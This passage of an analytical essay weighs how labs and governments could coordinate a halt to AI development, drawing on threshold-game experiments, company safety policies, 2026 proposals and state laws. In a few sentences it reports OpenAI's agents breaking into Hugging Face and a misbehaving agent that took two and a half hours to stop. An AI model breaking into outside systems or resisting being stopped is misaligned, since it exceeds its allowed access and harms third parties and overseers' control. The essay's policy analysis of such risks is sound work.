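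| Threshold | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the last row, only one group had any chance, and it was 7%.

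Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, which is where the theory said it would. Suppose everyone else has paid enough to reach the top of the range, and one player considers keeping back an expensive chip. The player saves €1 and gives up €0.05, a gain of €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range ten chips wide, the missing chip raises the chance of disaster by a tenth, which costs the player €1.50 on average, so it makes sense to pay. If the range is 20 chips wide, the average cost is only €0.75, and keeping the chip is the better bet. The general condition for paying is

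width of the range ≤ loss from disaster / net saving per chip

which gives 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. But in the 20-chip case the missing chip costs the ten players €7.50 between them, so each player does the sensible thing and the group heads for disaster.

Barrett and Dannenberg had found earlier that uncertainty about the severity of the disaster made no difference to cooperation. If the same is true of AI, arguments about whether the worst case is extinction or something milder may affect cooperation less than arguments about how close the threshold is.

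By the same formula, a loss ten times as large would let groups cooperate even if the range of possible thresholds were ten times as wide. Someone who is sure that human survival is at stake should therefore be willing to cooperate despite a lot of uncertainty about the threshold. But a lab also gains far more than €0.95 by not cooperating, and many of the people in charge do not believe the loss would happen. In other respects, cooperation on AI is easier than in the game because only a few companies and countries have to agree, they deal with one another repeatedly, and they can punish cheating, as the ozone treaty did with its limits on trade. However, a single lab that refuses to stop might cross an AI threshold alone, while in the game generous players could make up for a selfish one.

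### When the warning comes halfway through

The students in that experiment had the same information throughout. In reality, people begin with a vague idea of the danger and may get a better one later. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with groups of six playing ten rounds. The groups first heard that the threshold was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others learned that it was between $108 and $132.

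A warning that located the threshold to within 30% either way had no effect. When it located the threshold to within 10%, players gave much more, and the chance of avoiding disaster more than doubled, though many groups still failed.

No AI indicator comes close to that precision. Estimates of the project length at which AI becomes dangerous range from 80 to 2,000 hours, a factor of 25. If the length that AI can manage doubles every four months, someone who knew the threshold to within 10% could date the crossing to within about two and a half weeks.

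A warning may also show that the threshold is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* describes a follow-up experiment with 750 people. Groups of five were told to expect a threshold of 50 to 150 tokens, and halfway through, some learned that they would need about 150. These groups responded strongly, but only 28% reached 150 after a fairly precise warning and 36% after a very precise one, compared with 64% of groups that had known from the start that they needed exactly 150.

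Part of the reason is that a group could give at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds. A group that had given 60 by halfway, which was about right for the old target, needed 90 more to reach the new target of 150, so almost every player had to give almost the maximum in every round. A group that had given less than 50 could no longer reach the new target.

Hurlstone and colleagues describe earlier games in which many more groups succeeded when players could send one another pledges partway through. An intermediate target at the halfway point helped a little. In the follow-up, the pledges people made after the warning predicted what they gave better than their first pledges did. Governments that promise today to halt AI should therefore probably renew the promise whenever the evidence changes.

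### Promises made in advance

The researchers who prevented an algal bloom in a lake had chosen their alarm level beforehand. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed something similar for AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2024. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are missing. His main example was a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction.

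These commitments are attractive because people can sign them even if they disagree about the future. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to do this gives up nothing by agreeing to safeguards in case it can, and someone who expects it next year gets the safeguards. Companies also learn what to prepare. Karnofsky accepted that both the tests and the safeguards were immature, and he expected the first commitments to need revision.

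In its first safety policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if the danger from its models grew faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

The promise had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Shortly before, though, it had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company could also build these safeguards without stopping its training of models.

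In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. TIME reported that the company would now delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The company said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had reached a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, defended the change.

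These are fair points, and the one about unclear tests matches the threshold games, where players kept their pledges less often as the threshold became vaguer. But competition was already apparent in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. If a company can rewrite a promise as it becomes harder to keep, the promise is weak evidence of what the company will do at the critical moment. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has explicitly allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

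The acceleration threshold belongs to the newer kind of policy. When Anthropic meets it, the company must explain in its risk reports how serious it thinks the danger is and what it is doing about it. It does not have to pause, and it decides for itself whether to slow down. Amodei writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong", and Anthropic's current policy relies mostly on the company's willingness.

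Companies sometimes stop without a written trigger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". That is encouraging, but an intelligence explosion might not produce such a vivid warning before it was too late.

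### Three proposals from 2026

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary.

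That wording helped the letter spread. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that people could sign it even if they thought it was too early for a slowdown or disagreed about the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. In an early count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, including many senior people. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the letter was too soft. He thought readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, whereas many signers were worried about AI replacing humanity.

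Amodei went further in November. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time.

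| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Governments, once they have the tools | No immediate effect; would make a later halt faster |
| Amodei's wait | A much stronger model | Congress sets the rule in advance | Automatically, for 60 to 90 days |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | AI reaching an agreed level of ability | The labs, by agreement | Quickly once agreed, but with no date for agreeing |

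Amodei's wait is the only one that would start without a new decision, and it would matter more as progress sped up. If a lab needs six months to build each much stronger model, a 90-day wait stretches the cycle to nine months at most. If AI has cut that time to one month, the same wait could stretch the cycle to four. A lab might avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, so the law would need a good definition of "much stronger".

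The wait would also give outsiders a little time to examine the model. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 78 days, so a similar assessment would take up nearly all of a 90-day wait and couldn't be finished within a 60-day one.

Altman and Brockman's plan would be quick to apply if it worked, but they suggest measuring pretraining loss, which is easy to game. Competitors would also have to agree on each limit and on what counts as an adequate safeguard, without knowing which level is dangerous. The threshold games suggest that people fail to cooperate under that uncertainty.

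### Who gains, who refuses and who waits

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that leading companies would write rules that protect them from competition. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford tests and lawyers more easily than small ones. But the wait would most hurt the company with the strongest model, which for much of 2026 was Anthropic. Safety advocates have worried about a different kind of capture, in which companies weaken the rules. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) says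 that, under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That would be very hard to show for a danger whose point of no return may come years before anyone gets hurt.

Rivals are the harder problem. Axios compares the labs to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each player gains by defecting. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX's AI division was missing from the letter, although Elon Musk later backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. China is outside all of these plans. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company could catch up within about six months of an American pause. If so, a 60-to-90-day wait could use up between a third and half of that lead, though probably less, because labs could continue their research with older models. But a law that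 imposed the wait on every new generation of models would soon depend on China adopting a similar one.

Delay also leads to more deaths if AI would save lives. By Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 15 million people would die during a 90-day wait. Superintelligence would not save all of them, and the wait might not delay it by the full 90 days, but even the full 15 million is about 0.2% of the people now alive. Someone who counts only their lives, and treats each life as equal, should accept the wait if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by 0.2 percentage points. That is a small reduction to require of one wait, but repeated waits would add more deaths and be harder to justify if each lowered the risk by less than the last.

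The letter avoids most of these drawbacks, because building the tools for a slowdown delays nothing. Its weakness is that governments might build the tools and never use them.

### How long would a halt take under existing law?

Laws in force or about to take effect mostly require companies to provide information. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so that fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

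These deadlines are short, but they start only when the company notices the incident. OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face break-in about a week after it happened and disclosed it within two days, so New York's deadline would not have led to an earlier disclosure. Anthropic took about seven months to find its incident from January. The laws also define incidents mainly by harm or loss of control, so a company whose research had suddenly doubled in pace would have no incident to report. However, California requires regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and these could include a change in research pace.

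Checking what companies report takes longer. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the governor signed it in July 2026, but the audits do not begin until 2028, at least 17 months later. At the recent pace, the length of the tasks AI can finish would double four or five times in that time.

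None of these state laws gives an official the power to halt AI development across the country. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a federal draft that would let the government block individual models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could deprive Congress of some of the information it would need to decide when to use that power.

These steps suggest a response time of roughly six months to almost two years if the government needs a new law, not counting the time to write and pass it or to bring in other countries. Once a company has noticed a problem, reporting it takes three to 15 days. An outside investigation like METR's takes about 12 weeks, including a week to publish. The new law then has to come into force, which took three months in California after the governor signed it and will have taken 18 months in New York after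 the legislature passed it.

Frightened governments can move much faster. Britain took a week to go from advising people to stay apart to ordering a lockdown. But by then hospitals were filling up, and people could see why they were being asked to stay at home. A halt to AI development would have to come before most people had seen any harm.

### What could be ready beforehand

Most of the delay comes from steps that governments and companies could take now. Congress could decide in advance who may order a halt, what evidence that person needs and how quickly a court must review the order. It could also set when the halt ends unless renewed, which would reassure some of the people who fear a permanent ban, including an OpenAI employee who signed the letter but promised to fight a permanent pause.

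Labs also need legal permission to cooperate. Geoff Penington, another OpenAI employee who signed the letter, warned that a coordinated slowdown may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product. A narrow exemption would take months to negotiate, and nobody would want to start during an emergency.

Inspectors could already be in place before a warning comes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how the company has given six METR staff access much like its own employees'. People who already know a lab's records should need less than 11 weeks to check a warning, though Anthropic can still require them to omit some details from their reports. Governments could also keep a register of large collections of AI chips, so they know where a halt has to take effect.

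The United States and China could draft an agreement and work out how each would check on the other before agreeing on when to use it. Mowshowitz quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who thinks it is urgent to build this capacity even though the world may never need it. It is also the part of the preparation that one country can't do alone, because inspectors can't count chips in a data centre they aren't allowed to enter.

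A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Labs and governments could hold a yearly drill in which a lab stops a large training run on an order from outside and officials time how long it takes. OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop one misbehaving agent after a person began reviewing it, and nobody has published how long it would take to stop every large training run in a country.

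With the legal powers, the inspectors and the list of chips in place, one country might be able to respond in a few weeks instead of a year or more, though this is a guess because no country has tried it. Preparation could also tempt people to wait longer, because being able to stop quickly makes waiting seem safer. Someone would still have to give the order on evidence that other experts dispute, while the companies involved were earning more than ever.
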